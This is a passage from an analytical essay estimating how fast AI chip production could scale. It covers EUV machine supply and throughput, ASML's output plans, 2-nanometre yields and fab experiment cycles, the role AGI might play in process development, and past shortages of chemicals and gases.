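75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this to three and a half. The machines can be reused, so three and a half of them can make a gigawatt of chips every year.

Patel estimates that chipmakers will have about 700 EUV machines in 2030. He starts with the 250 to 300 they already had in early 2026, then adds 70 for 2026 and 80 for 2027, with yearly additions rising to 100 in 2030. If all of these machines made AI chips, they could produce enough each year to use 200 gigawatts of power. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked about adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of the machines.

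By the same arithmetic, Terafab's goal of a terawatt of chips a year would take about 3,500 machines, five times Patel's figure for the whole fleet in 2030. ASML would need about 32 years to build that many at 110 a year.

Patel's estimate for 2030 is slightly generous because it includes the 100 machines that ASML would ship that year, most of which would spend much of the year in crates or being tested. Without them, the fleet would be about 600 machines, enough for 170 gigawatts. Phones and computers would still need advanced chips, so AI would not get all of this capacity.

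### 75 wafers an hour or 230

ASML rates its current low-NA model, the 3800E, at 230 wafers an hour, about three times the speed Patel assumes. He doesn't explain how he got his number, but the gap has several likely causes.

Part of the shortfall probably comes from the dose of light needed to expose the photoresist. A machine's rated speed assumes a standard dose, but chipmakers often use more for the finest patterns, because with too little light, random variation leaves gaps and rough edges. A higher dose from the same source takes longer. Many machines in the fleet are also older and slower than the 3800E. Fabs lose more time to test wafers, repeated exposures and waiting for wafers from other tools. Patel's 90 per cent may account for breakdowns and maintenance but not all of these other losses.

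The choice of speed matters more than anything else in the calculation:

| Wafers an hour | Machines per gigawatt a year | Gigawatts a year from 700 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3.4 | 207 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 276 |
| 150 | 1.7 | 414 |
| 230 | 1.1 | 635 |

Wafer production in 2025 provides a rough check. Epoch AI put the supply of 3 to 5 nanometre wafers at no more than 3.5 million. Even if each went through an EUV machine 20 times, they would have needed only 70 million passes. A fleet of 250 machines running at 230 wafers an hour for 90 per cent of the year could have made about 450 million. Memory makers, research lines and other nodes also used EUV machines, but they can hardly have used five sixths of the fleet's capacity. At 75 wafers an hour, the fleet could have made about 150 million passes, leaving a plausible 80 million for everything else.

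Patel's speed is therefore much closer than ASML's to what the average machine achieved in 2025, and may be a little high. But it is probably too low for new machines. Dassen told analysts in July that adding 30 per cent more machines in 2027 would add about 45 per cent more wafer capacity, because the mix would no longer include the slower 3600D. Patel says he ignores such improvements for simplicity, so on this point his 200 gigawatts is more likely to be too low than too high.

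### How firm is the ceiling?

In March 2026, Patel said that ASML would make only slightly more than 100 EUV machines a year by the end of the decade, even if its supply chain expanded very aggressively. Four months later, ASML was investigating whether it could make 110 in 2028. If it does, it will exceed Patel's maximum about two years early.

ASML may not reach 110 EUV machines a year, since it has fallen well short of its plans before. In 2022 it planned to have capacity for 90 a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*, but it shipped about half that number in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it sold only 17, a rate of 68 a year.

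Even if ASML meets its new plans, the fleet in 2030 will not be much larger than Patel expected, because ASML will have built most of those machines by 2028 anyway. The table below uses his starting fleet of 250 to 300 machines and his figure of 3.5 machines per gigawatt.

| ASML's output | Fleet at the end of 2030 | Gigawatts a year, if all serve AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast | About 700 | 200 |
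| 110 a year from 2028 | 730–780 | 210–220 |
| 122 a year from 2028 | 770–820 | 220–230 |
| 110 in 2028, then 30% more each year | 840–890 | 240–250 |

Patel attributes much of the limit to companies' reluctance to invest rather than to physics. He says few companies in the supply chain believe the demand AI companies predict, so each one builds a little less than its customer asks for, and the shortfall grows along the chain. They have some reason to be careful, because the chip industry has a history of booms and busts, and a supplier that expands for a boom may end up with an empty factory.

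Demand was in doubt as recently as October 2025, when ASML (2025) told investors only that it did not expect its 2026 sales to fall below those of 2025. It now expects them to rise by 36 per cent. The Korea Times notes that current supply largely reflects orders from around 2025, so some of the 2026 shortage comes from decisions chipmakers made when they were less sure about AI.

Customers can afford to pay more for EUV machines. ASML took in $4.59 billion from 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or about $270 million each, so the three and a half needed to make chips for a gigawatt of AI computing cost just under $1 billion. Patel puts the cost of the full gigawatt at about $50 billion. A company would pay several times the current price for the machines if that got it chips sooner. ASML has negotiated price increases with its main customers that will take full effect from 2028, and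 it now asks for down payments that Dassen calls "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. The higher prices and down payments give ASML more reason to expand. It is still not accepting orders for 2029 and 2030, partly because it does not yet know how many machines it will be able to build.

The quick rise in ASML's plans during 2026 suggests that output up to about 110 machines a year was limited mostly by ASML's willingness to expand. Once customers asked for more, ASML found the capacity in buildings it already had. Above that level, the limit until 2029 looks much more physical, because ASML can't open the new campus or finish the mirrors right away, even with more money. Patel also stresses that very few specialists know how to make these parts and that training more takes years.

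It is hard to name a fixed maximum for EUV machine production after 2029, because ASML and Zeiss could both build more factories. The main constraint is then how fast production can grow from year to year. Making ten times as many wafers with machines of the same speed would take ten times as many machines, or about 2,750 if the starting fleet is 275.

| ASML's output after reaching 110 in 2028 | Year in which the fleet reaches ten times its early-2026 size |
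|---|---|
| Stays at 110 a year | 2049 |
| Grows by 30% a year | 2035 |
| Doubles every year | 2032 |

These dates ignore machine retirements and installation time, and faster machines would bring them forward. AGI could help design and plan new factories and find faults, and it could replace some of the scarce specialists if much of what they know can be written down. But it could not polish or coat a mirror without the right equipment, which someone would have to build first. Even if ASML doubled its output every year from 2028, far faster than it has planned, the tenfold fleet would arrive more than five years after late 2026.

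### More wafers from each machine

Faster machines raise output without extra clean room space at the fab, and upgrades can speed up machines already installed. ASML (2026) says many of its upgrades are mostly software, so they take little machine time to install and raise output immediately. A 5 per cent gain on each of 300 machines would add as much capacity as 15 new ones, or nearly three months of ASML's production in 2026.

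ASML's EUV machines are also getting faster. In April 2026 ASML raised the rating of the 3800E from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. The next model, the 3800F, will process 260 an hour, 13 per cent more. ASML will introduce it in 2027 but make only small quantities that year, so it won't add much capacity until 2028.

The larger gain depends on a brighter light source. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt source and expects it to bring the low-NA machine to 330 wafers an hour in 2031. Patel puts the current power at about 500 watts. Speed less than doubles when the power doubles, because the stages still need time to move and swap wafers. But a fleet running at 330 wafers an hour instead of 230 would print 43 per cent more wafers, as long as the fab's other tools kept up.

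High-NA machines reduce the number of exposures needed rather than making each exposure faster. Numerical aperture, or NA, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and a wider cone can print finer detail. A High-NA machine can print 8-nanometre features in one exposure, compared with 13 nanometres for a low-NA machine (Shilov 2024, *ASML to Ship Multiple High-NA Tools in 2025, Expands Production Capacities*). With low-NA machines, chipmakers have to split the finest patterns over several exposures. ASML's customers report that High-NA can replace three EUV masks with one and cut the process steps for such a layer from about 100 to 10.

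Suppose that 6 of the 20 EUV passes on a wafer go to two patterns that need three passes each. If High-NA machines printed each of those patterns in one pass, the low-NA machines would have only 14 passes left per wafer, so the same low-NA fleet could print 43 per cent more wafers. If both kinds of machine ran at the same speed, a fleet of 700 low-NA machines would need about 100 High-NA ones, or one for every seven. In 2022, ASML planned to be able to build 20 High-NA machines a year by 2027 or 2028. Building 100 at that rate would take five years.

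High-NA machines cost about $400 million each, roughly twice the $200 million that Khaleej Times gives for a low-NA machine. At equal speed, they therefore save money only where one high-NA pass replaces more than two low-NA passes. They also expose only half the usual area at once. That is enough for a phone processor, but a chipmaker would have to print a large AI die in two halves that meet exactly. A group led by TSMC and ASML wants to introduce larger masks in the first half of the 2030s, which could remove this problem.

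Intel has gone furthest with High-NA machines. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel uses them to print some layers of its 18A process for processors it already sells, though Intel can also print those layers on low-NA machines. Samsung plans to use High-NA for memory in 2028 and for logic later. TSMC does not expect to use it in volume production until around 2030, so most AI processors will depend on low-NA machines until then.

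## From first wafer to volume production at the 2-nanometre node

A fully equipped fab still needs a process, the exact sequence of steps and tool settings that turns blank wafers into working chips. Most large chips made with a new process fail at first, and engineers find out why mainly by making wafers and measuring them. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei says that developing a new process, building capacity for it and ramping it up takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". In Taiwan, building the fab takes only about two of those years.

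### N2, 18A and SF2

TSMC's 2-nanometre process, N2, is the company's first to use nanosheet transistors, in which the gate that switches the current completely surrounds the channel that carries it. Intel's competing 18A process and Samsung's SF2 use the same general design.

Before volume production comes a stage called risk production. The chipmaker runs customers' designs before the process has passed all its tests, and the customers accept that many of the chips may fail. TSMC planned this stage of N2 for 2024. Volume production followed in the last quarter of 2025 at two sites in Taiwan, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, "with good yield", according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). (Jacobs, in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*, had Kaohsiung starting first and Hsinchu later, but TSMC's own account is probably more reliable.)

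TSMC doesn't say what yield counts as good. In mid-2025, analysts at KeyBanc, an American bank, estimated yields for all three companies. Those estimates are in the last column of this table, and the dates and fourth column come from the companies.

| Process | Risk production | Volume production | Company statement on yield | Analysts' estimate, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | 2024 (planned) | Last quarter of 2025 | "Good" | 65% |
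| Intel 18A | April 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Under 0.4 defects per square centimetre (September 2024) | 55% |
| Samsung SF2 | | Second half of 2025 | | 40% |
| TSMC A14, the node after N2 | 2027 (planned) | 2028 (planned) | Close to 90% on a test memory (July 2026) | |

The start of volume production is a poor guide to when chips arrive in quantity. N2 brought in only 3 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, two quarters after the official start. Its share reached 8 per cent in the third quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). TSMC's total revenue also grew, so N2 revenue roughly tripled in three months.

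Press reports on wafer numbers also suggest a steep climb. *20.000 Wafer pro Monat* (Niederste-Berg, 2026) put N2 output at 20,000 wafers a month in July. By late September TSMC was aiming for 120,000 a month by the end of the year, 20 per cent more than its earlier goal, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC muscle encore sa production de puces en 2 nm* (2026). That target probably refers to how many wafers the installed tools could start each month, since a wafer started in December won't be finished until spring. 张 reported that TSMC expects the N2 family's yearly capacity to more than double in 2027.

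### Why large chips fail first

A single particle or badly printed line can ruin a chip. Suppose that fatal defects land on a wafer at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre. A die with an area of *A* square centimetres then has *A* × *D* of them on average, and the chance that it has none is:

**yield = exp(−*A* × *D*)**

The largest die an EUV machine can print in one exposure is 8.6 square centimetres, and the compute dies in NVIDIA's top processors are close to that size. A phone processor is closer to one square centimetre. The last column below assumes a wafer has room for 60 of the large dies.

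| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a 1 cm² die | Yield of an 8.6 cm² die | Working large dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 18% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 42% | 25 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 65% | 39 |

A process can therefore be good enough for phones and almost useless for AI. AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* describes anything below 0.5 defects per square centimetre as usually good, but at 0.5 only one large die in a hundred works. TSMC's 7-nanometre process had reached 0.09 three quarters after volume production began, which would give a large die a yield of about 46 per cent. Low early yields on large dies are one reason to start a new process with small phone chips. Jacobs describes this as TSMC's usual practice, although N2 began with designs for both phones and AI.

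The formula also explains why yield estimates are hard to compare. KeyBanc's 65 per cent estimate for N2 would mean 0.43 defects per square centimetre if the die were phone-sized, and 0.05 if it were the largest possible.

Yields on test memories are even easier to misread, because the circuits are so small. In 2024, more than a year before mass production, N2 was yielding over 80 per cent on a 256-megabit memory, according to AnandTech's *TSMC performance and yields of 2nm on track* (2024). N2 fits about 38 megabits into a square millimetre, so that memory covers only about 0.07 square centimetres. An 80 per cent yield therefore implies about three defects per square centimetre, a density at which almost no large die would work. If A14's memory is about as dense, its yield of nearly 90 per cent implies about 1.5 defects per square centimetre. TSMC would then still have to remove more than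 nine tenths of A14's defects to reach 0.1 per square centimetre.

These conversions are rough. Memory cells are packed more tightly than most circuits, so small defects affect them more. The formula also somewhat underestimates yield for large dies, because real defects tend to cluster and leave more dies untouched. Designers can also include spare circuits, or sell a chip with its faulty parts switched off.

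Engineers can't calculate a good recipe in advance because there are so many steps and they affect each other. If a process has 1,000 steps and each leaves 99.9 per cent of dies unharmed, only 37 per cent survive them all, compared with 90 per cent if each step leaves 99.99 per cent unharmed. A step may also work on a test film but fail on a real wafer because heat from a later step changes the material.

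Some defects come from random variation in the EUV light. Chipmakers can reduce this variation with a higher dose, but each machine then processes fewer wafers. Harry Levinson, a lithography expert interviewed by Semiconductor Engineering, calls the variation a fundamental physical constraint.

### About three rounds of experiments a year

A wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in an advanced fab. A 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 printed layers, so each layer takes 1.4 to 2 days on average. The tools probably need only about half a day of that to deposit, print, etch, clean and measure. On this rough estimate, processing takes five or six weeks and the wafer spends the other eight to fifteen weeks waiting for tools.

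Queues are long because fab owners keep expensive tools busy. For a single tool with wafers arriving at random, queueing theory gives:

**average wait = processing time × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)**

Here *u* is the fraction of time the tool is in use. At 50 per cent the average wait equals the processing time, at 80 per cent it is four times as long, and at 90 per cent nine times. Fabs have shorter waits because they own several of most tools and schedule arrivals, but their queues still grow sharply as the tools approach full use. Managers can send urgent wafers to the front of every queue, which delays all the others. They can also leave tools idle part of the time, which is expensive when EUV machines are scarce.

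Suppose a wafer takes 16 weeks to process, and testing it, working out what went wrong and choosing the next recipe takes two more. If each round of experiments depends on the results of the one before, engineers can complete about 2.9 rounds a year.

Engineers can test many changes in each round. A 30-centimetre wafer has an area of about 700 square centimetres, so at 0.1 defects per square centimetre it has about 70 defects. To detect a 10 per cent difference in defects between two recipes with reasonable confidence, engineers need about 12 wafers per recipe, or roughly one standard box of 25 in total. A line running 20,000 wafers a month could make hundreds of these comparisons. Engineers could start new tests every day and get results continuously, but each result would come from a test designed with what they knew four months earlier.

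Engineers also use partial runs, known as short loops. To improve one etch, for example, they can within days deposit the film, print the pattern, etch it and cut the wafer open to inspect the result. Short loops don't test how the etch affects the 500 steps after it, so engineers still have to confirm the result on wafers that go through the full process.

### What better intelligence could speed up

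AGI could read test results and choose the next experiment in minutes instead of two weeks, but this alone would raise the number of rounds only from 2.9 to 3.25 a year. The gain would be much larger if AGI learned more from each round or if its wafers spent less time waiting.

The table below shows how long it would take to cut defects from 0.5 per square centimetre to less than 0.1. The 30 and 60 per cent figures are made up, to show how much each kind of improvement matters.

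| | Weeks per round | Defects removed per round | Rounds needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of analysis | 18 | 30% | 5 | 90 weeks |
| Instant analysis | 16 | 30% | 5 | 80 weeks |
| Instant analysis, better experiments | 16 | 60% | 2 | 32 weeks |
| The same, with no queues | 6 | 60% | 2 | 12 weeks |

It is unclear whether AGI could remove 60 per cent of the defects in one round. It could examine every measurement from every tool, which no team of people can do. Boyd Finlay of the software company Tignis told Semiconductor Engineering that advanced lithography alone has more than 1,000 settings and readings to monitor. AGI could also look for many causes of failure at once, whereas engineers often investigate them one at a time. But if removing one defect reveals a second, and removing the second reveals a third, even a perfect analyst needs three rounds to remove them all.

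Simulation could replace some rounds. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency*, Timothy Costa of NVIDIA says that the company's software runs simulations of processes and transistors 20 to 100 times faster. But faster simulation helps only where the model is accurate, and models are least accurate for new materials. In the same article, Laura Matz of the chemical company Merck says that it isn't clear whether a new material works until it has been through the full process in a fab. She says that, by initial estimates, Merck's algorithms could halve the number of wafers needed to tune a material.

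Those claims all come from companies that sell to fabs, and chipmakers rarely publish yield data that could confirm them. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik et al., 2023) describes a more careful test at the toolmaker Lam Research. Engineers and algorithms competed to find settings for etching a deep, narrow hole on a simulated tool, paying a notional fee for every test. The best engineer reached the target at a cost of $105,000. Algorithms working alone almost never beat that, but when an engineer did the rough tuning and an algorithm did the fine tuning, the cost fell by about half.

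This is decent evidence that good choices can halve the number of experiments for a single step, and AI in 2026 is far more capable than the algorithms in that study. It is much weaker evidence about a whole process, in which the steps interact and each full test takes months. Matz similarly argues that speeding up one stage of materials development saves little time if the next stage takes as long as before.

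Chips also have to last for years, so engineers age samples quickly by running them hot. A standard test lasts 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at 125°C. The usual formula for how much faster a chip ages in the test is:

**speed-up = exp[(*E* ÷ *k*) × (1/*T*<sub>use</sub> − 1/*T*<sub>test</sub>)]**

*E* is the energy needed to trigger the failure, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. With a typical *E* of 0.7 electronvolts and a normal operating temperature of 55°C, the chip ages about 78 times faster in the test than in normal use, so the test equals nearly nine years of normal use. If the chip normally runs at 85°C, the test equals only a little over one year, though testers can speed up ageing further by raising the voltage.

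Testing at 150°C would give the same amount of ageing in under two weeks. But at higher temperatures chips fail in ways they never would in normal use, so the results are less informative. AGI might predict lifetimes from much shorter tests if it understood each failure well enough, but it would need data from real ageing to check those predictions. Engineers can run the tests while still improving yield, so the tests don't add their full length to the schedule. TSMC's 2024 annual report describes reliability staff working alongside researchers throughout development.

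### Copying a process that works

A company that wants more chips can install the same tools in another fab and run a process it already has, rather than develop a new one. TSMC did this in Arizona, where its first fab uses a 4-nanometre process that the company already ran in Taiwan. The fab made its first engineering wafers in April 2024 and entered volume production in the last quarter of that year. The ramp therefore took between six and eight months, enough time for at most two full rounds of experiments. TSMC reported that the fab's yield was comparable to that of its fabs in Taiwan.

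Two rounds can be enough because most defects caused by the recipe or the chip design have been fixed by then. The remaining problems are local. For example, a pump may shed particles, a new tool may etch slightly faster than its counterpart in Taiwan, or the staff may need practice. Intel tries to keep such differences small with a rule it calls "Copy Exactly!", under which a new fab matches the original down to details such as pipework.

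The second fab can also start before engineers have finished improving the first. TSMC planned to ramp five N2 fabs in 2026, and it says that N2's yield is improving faster than 3-nanometre yield did, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). Two quarters before volume production, N2's defect density was already lower than that of TSMC's previous three generations at the same stage, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reported. Running several fabs at once may help, because engineers see rare defects sooner with more wafers, and a fix found in one fab usually works in the others.

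A newcomer such as Terafab has to either license a recipe or spend years developing its own. Even a licensed recipe would take a newcomer longer to set up than TSMC needed in Arizona, because TSMC could send engineers who had already run the process in Taiwan.

Copying an existing fab also increases computing power faster than moving to a new process. According to Jacobs, N2 fits about 15 per cent more transistors in the same area than an improved version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process. N2 also runs 10 to 15 per cent faster at the same power, or uses 25 to 30 per cent less power at the same speed. A14 should improve on N2 by similar amounts. If a chip could make full use of both the extra transistors and the extra speed, each generation would raise computing power per wafer by 30 to 40 per cent at most. A tenfold increase would then take seven to nine generations, or about 20 years if each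 takes roughly two and a half years, as from N2 to A14. A second fab running the same process doubles output after about two years of construction in Taiwan and six to eight months of ramp-up, if its owner can get the tools.

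## Photoresist, neon and quartz: how fast chemical supply can be rebuilt

A company that copies a working process into a second fab also has to use the same chemicals. Engineers tune each step for particular acids, resists and gases, and changing one of them can undo months of work on yield. Many of these materials come from only a few suppliers. Several sudden shortages since 2019 give some idea of how quickly the industry can replace a supplier, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly it could make ten times as much of these materials.

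### Purity and qualification

Fabs use hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean wafers. Crude hydrogen fluoride is easy to make by mixing sulphuric acid with the mineral fluorspar, but it can contain arsenic and phosphorus, which chipmakers add to silicon to control how it conducts. Lightly treated silicon has only about one added atom for every 50 million silicon atoms, so even traces in the wrong place can ruin a transistor. The purest grade of hydrofluoric acid, which is hydrogen fluoride in water, contains one part per trillion of impurities, according to Moon's *Korea Achieves First Self-Reliance in 'Hydrofluoric Acid'*.

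Purification is the scarce skill. *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019) notes that Japan makes less than 5 per cent of the world's hydrogen fluoride, but cites Japanese press reports that the country makes about 70 per cent of what chipmakers use for etching, partly by refining crude product from China.

Photoresist is harder to copy because each supplier has its own recipe of polymers and light-sensitive compounds and adjusts it for each customer and layer. For a new node, the resist supplier and the chipmaker go through hundreds of rounds of testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production*.

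Before a fab uses a new material in production, it has to qualify the material by showing on its own wafers that yield doesn't suffer. Laboratory analysis can't replace this test, because two batches that look identical in the laboratory may leave different numbers of defects. The Taiwanese news site Cnyes (2026) lists four stages for resist: a performance test, a small trial, a trial on batches of wafers and final release. Chipmakers usually need about a year to requalify a material, which is enough time for three consecutive full passes through the fab.

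Goodman and colleagues explain that when a fab switches resist suppliers, it has to repeat its tests from scratch, even if the new resist has nominally the same formula. Resist keeps for only three to six months, so a fab can't store enough to last through a year of tests. A fab is much safer if it qualifies a second supplier before it needs one.

### Japan's export controls, 2019

On 1 July 2019, amid a dispute over forced labour under colonial rule, Japan announced controls on three materials it sold to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic used largely in displays. Exporters would need a separate licence for each shipment. SGGP reported that Japan expected each review to take about three months, while Korean chipmakers typically kept only one or two months of stock.

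*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) estimates that Japan's export controls cut its hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2019. The paper compares these exports with Japan's exports of similar chemicals and its exports to other countries.

Korean chipmakers found other sources within months. Monthly imports from Taiwan rose from $0.4 million in June to $2.6 million in August. Later that year SK Hynix began using hydrogen fluoride from a Korean supplier after a quality test that took months, according to NDTV. The Korean company Soulbrain had an expanded plant ready by the start of January 2020, six months after the controls began. The government helped by cutting the permit time for chemical facilities from 75 days to 30. But the Taipei Times (2019) had reported in August that Soulbrain's plant was already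 under construction, so the project took longer than six months.

Kim, Park and Moon's *A Wake-Up Call for Accelerated Localization* reports that Japan's share of South Korea's hydrofluoric acid imports fell from 43.9 to 12.3 per cent within a year, and that the feared factory stoppages never happened. South Korea also mostly stayed with its new sources. Imports from Japan fell by 86 per cent between 2018 and 2020, then rose by 34 per cent in 2021, according to Asia Economy's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*. That still left them at less than a fifth of their 2018 level.

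Photoresist was a bigger worry, because around 90 per cent of South Korea's photoresist imports came from Japan. But the controls covered only EUV resist, which was less than 1 per cent of the trade category by quantity. Japan approved some shipments in August, and in December it began allowing licences covering three years of supply (Shilov 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*).

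Samsung also bought EUV resist from a plant in Belgium. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the value of South Korea's resist imports from Belgium rose about tenfold in the first quarter of the controls, mostly because the price per kilogram rose. That fits a switch to EUV resist, which costs thousands of dollars a kilogram. But the plant already existed and the Japanese resist maker JSR part-owned it, so it was hardly a new supplier.

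Dongjin Semichem, a Korean maker of older resists, is better evidence of how long a new supplier takes. It stepped up work on EUV resist after the controls began, and Samsung let it test the resist on an EUV production line. The resist passed Samsung's reliability test in December 2021, almost two and a half years after the controls began. An industry source quoted in ETNews' *Samsung Hwaseong plant passed final approval* considered even two years very fast. ETNews' *Application of process on the 1 of semiconductor mass production lines* (2022) reported that Samsung was using the resist in mass production a year after the test, but for only one layer.

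Companies without such a partner can take much longer. Shanghai Sinyang, a Chinese chemical company, has worked on photoresist since about 2016 but sells only modest amounts of a type for older DUV machines, according to the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai. In 2025 Chinese suppliers met less than 1 per cent of Chinese demand for ArF resist, which the most advanced DUV machines use, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc chỉ tự sản xuất được 3% vật liệu quang khắc*.

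### Ukrainian neon, 2022

Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines print with lasers whose gas is 95 per cent neon. Even leading-edge fabs need neon, because they still print most layers with DUV. Neon makes up only about 0.0018 per cent of air, but steelworks can collect it as a by-product because they already separate air to get oxygen.

Ukraine supplied about half the world's neon when Russia invaded in February 2022, according to DeCarlo and Goodman's *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors*. The research firm TrendForce put Ukraine's share of capacity at nearly 70 per cent, as reported in Evertiq's *Ukrainian-Russian conflict affects semiconductor gas supply*. The price South Korea paid for Chinese neon rose from an average of $350,000 a tonne in the first quarter of 2022 to $2.28 million in the second, according to Daum's *SK hynix won't be importing neon gas from 2024*.

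Chipmakers were partly prepared for a disruption to neon supply. Their stocks ranged from about one month's use to a year's, and some had found other suppliers after fighting in Ukraine in 2014 pushed the price up by 600 per cent. China had also added a lot of production capacity since then, according to DeCarlo and Goodman.

South Korea began producing its own neon just before the invasion. The steelmaker POSCO started commercial production in January 2022, using an existing air separation plant, and the gas company TEMC purified the neon. The unit could make 22,000 cubic metres a year, about 16 per cent of Korean demand, according to Asia Economy's *POSCO Achieves Localization of Production Facilities and Technology*. SK Hynix began using the gas in April, and by October Korean neon met about 40 per cent of the company's needs, according to Asia Economy's *SK Hynix Achieves Domestic Production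 of Essential Semiconductor Material 'Neon Gas'*. SK Hynix was using the neon only about three months after commercial production began, although POSCO and TEMC must have started on the equipment well before that.

SK hynix described its neon supply as stable, and no large chipmaker appears to have stopped a fab for lack of neon. But demand for memory chips slumped in the second half of 2022, which probably made the shortage easier to survive.

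### The Spruce Pine flood, 2024

Wafer makers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and impurities in the quartz can get into the silicon. An estimated 70 to 90 per cent of the world's supply of natural quartz that is pure enough comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where Sibelco and The Quartz Corp mine it.

Hurricane Helene flooded the area in late September 2024, and both companies stopped work. Sibelco restarted about two weeks later. Stocks further along the supply chain could cover a gap that short, and chip output did not appear to fall. Nobody had to open a new mine or qualify a different quartz, so the flood is poor evidence of how long either would take. If it had destroyed the processing plants, wafer makers might have had to rely much more on synthetic quartz, which costs more.

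### Helium and resist solvents, 2026

Fabs use helium to cool wafers and find leaks in vacuum chambers. Qatar made about a third of the world's supply until February 2026, when Iranian strikes hit its Ras Laffan gas complex, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Production stopped within days, and the war closed the Strait of Hormuz to most Western commercial shipping.

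Taiwan was badly exposed because nearly 88 per cent of its rare-gas imports came from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). In March, a sales manager at VAT, a Swiss maker of chip-industry components, said the shortage was already affecting his company's production (Reuters, *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say*, 2026).

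By July the United States had become the largest source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). China temporarily banned helium exports the same month.

Leading-edge output grew despite the helium shortage. TSMC's 2-nanometre sales climbed steeply in the third quarter of 2026, and it must have started most of the wafers it sold then after Qatar stopped production. Output might have grown faster with plentiful helium, and smaller chipmakers may have had more trouble.

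Damage from the strikes will cut Qatar's yearly helium exports by 14 per cent and could take up to five years to repair, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. This cut equals about 5 per cent of world supply. The rest of the loss depends mainly on when ships can leave the Gulf and the undamaged plants can restart.

The war also led to a shortage of PGME and PGMEA, two solvents used in photoresist. Japan gets about 40 per cent of its naphtha, a light petroleum product, from the Middle East. Its chemical plants turn naphtha into propylene and then, through further steps, into these solvents. Cnyes reported that by April 2026 six of Japan's 12 naphtha crackers had cut output and resist makers were warning Samsung and SK Hynix of shortages.

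Companies in China and South Korea make the same solvents, but switching suppliers means requalifying the resist, which takes about a year. The Russian technology site MForum (2026) put resist makers' stocks at only two to six months. These reports were warnings, so they are weak evidence that any fab made fewer chips. They show that a shortage of a fairly ordinary chemical, several steps before the fab, can require the same slow tests as losing a resist supplier.

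### How long new plants take

| Plant | Count starts | Opening | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dongjin Semichem, photoresist, South Korea | Construction, April 2020 | May 2021 | 13 months |
| JSR, photoresist, Taiwan | Joint venture, April 2026 | 2028 at the earliest (planned) | At least 20 months |
| GlobalWafers, silicon wafers, Texas | Groundbreaking, December 2022 | May 2025 | 29 months |

Dongjin's plant cost $18 million, according to ETNews, less than a tenth of the price of one EUV machine. It opened to make older resists, and Dongjin planned to add EUV resist later. Samsung began using Dongjin's EUV resist in production about 32 months after construction began. Dongjin spent most of that time on the chemistry and testing.

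JSR already makes EUV resist, so it mainly has to show that resist from its Taiwanese plant matches what it makes elsewhere. If the plant opens in early 2028 and qualification takes the usual year, TSMC could use the plant's resist in production in 2029. The plant should also speed up development, because JSR currently ships samples from Japan, the United States and Belgium, which adds weeks to each round of tests.

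GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese company, announced its Texas plant in June 2022 and opened it on schedule. Chipmakers then had to test the wafers on their own lines. Not counting those tests, the plant took about as long to build as an American fab, and several months longer than a fab typically takes in Taiwan.

A resist plant can therefore be ready when a new fab is, if both projects start together and the supplier already has a working recipe. Suppliers may be reluctant to start that early because the fab might open late or never, but chipmakers could easily afford to pay them to do it. Goodman and colleagues found that South Korea imported about $34 million a month of the three controlled materials from Japan and exported $8.4 billion a month of chips and display parts, about 250 times as much.

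AGI could shorten qualification by suggesting better recipes and predicting which ones will fail. Many of the hundreds of test rounds could go quickly because they need only short loops on a single printed layer. The final test still needs wafers that go through the whole fab, but if one full pass were enough instead of three, qualification might take about six months instead of a year.

### Ten times the volume

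During the shortages, chipmakers used up stocks, paid more, or bought from other existing plants. These responses can keep output steady after a supplier is lost, but switching suppliers can't raise world output tenfold. How hard a tenfold increase would be depends on how much of each material chips need.

Resist looks surprisingly easy. Suppose that each EUV layer uses 2 millilitres and each leading-edge wafer has 20 such layers. The 3.5 million wafers made at 3 to 5 nanometres in 2025 would then need:

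3.5 million × 20 × 2 ml = 140,000 litres a year

Dongjin's plant can make 32,000 gallons of resist a month, or about 120,000 litres. One plant of that size could supply ten times the 2025 volume. EUV resist needs stricter filtering and testing than older types, so in practice it would take more than one plant, as well as more of the special polymers. Even so, experienced suppliers could probably build enough capacity while the fabs were under construction.

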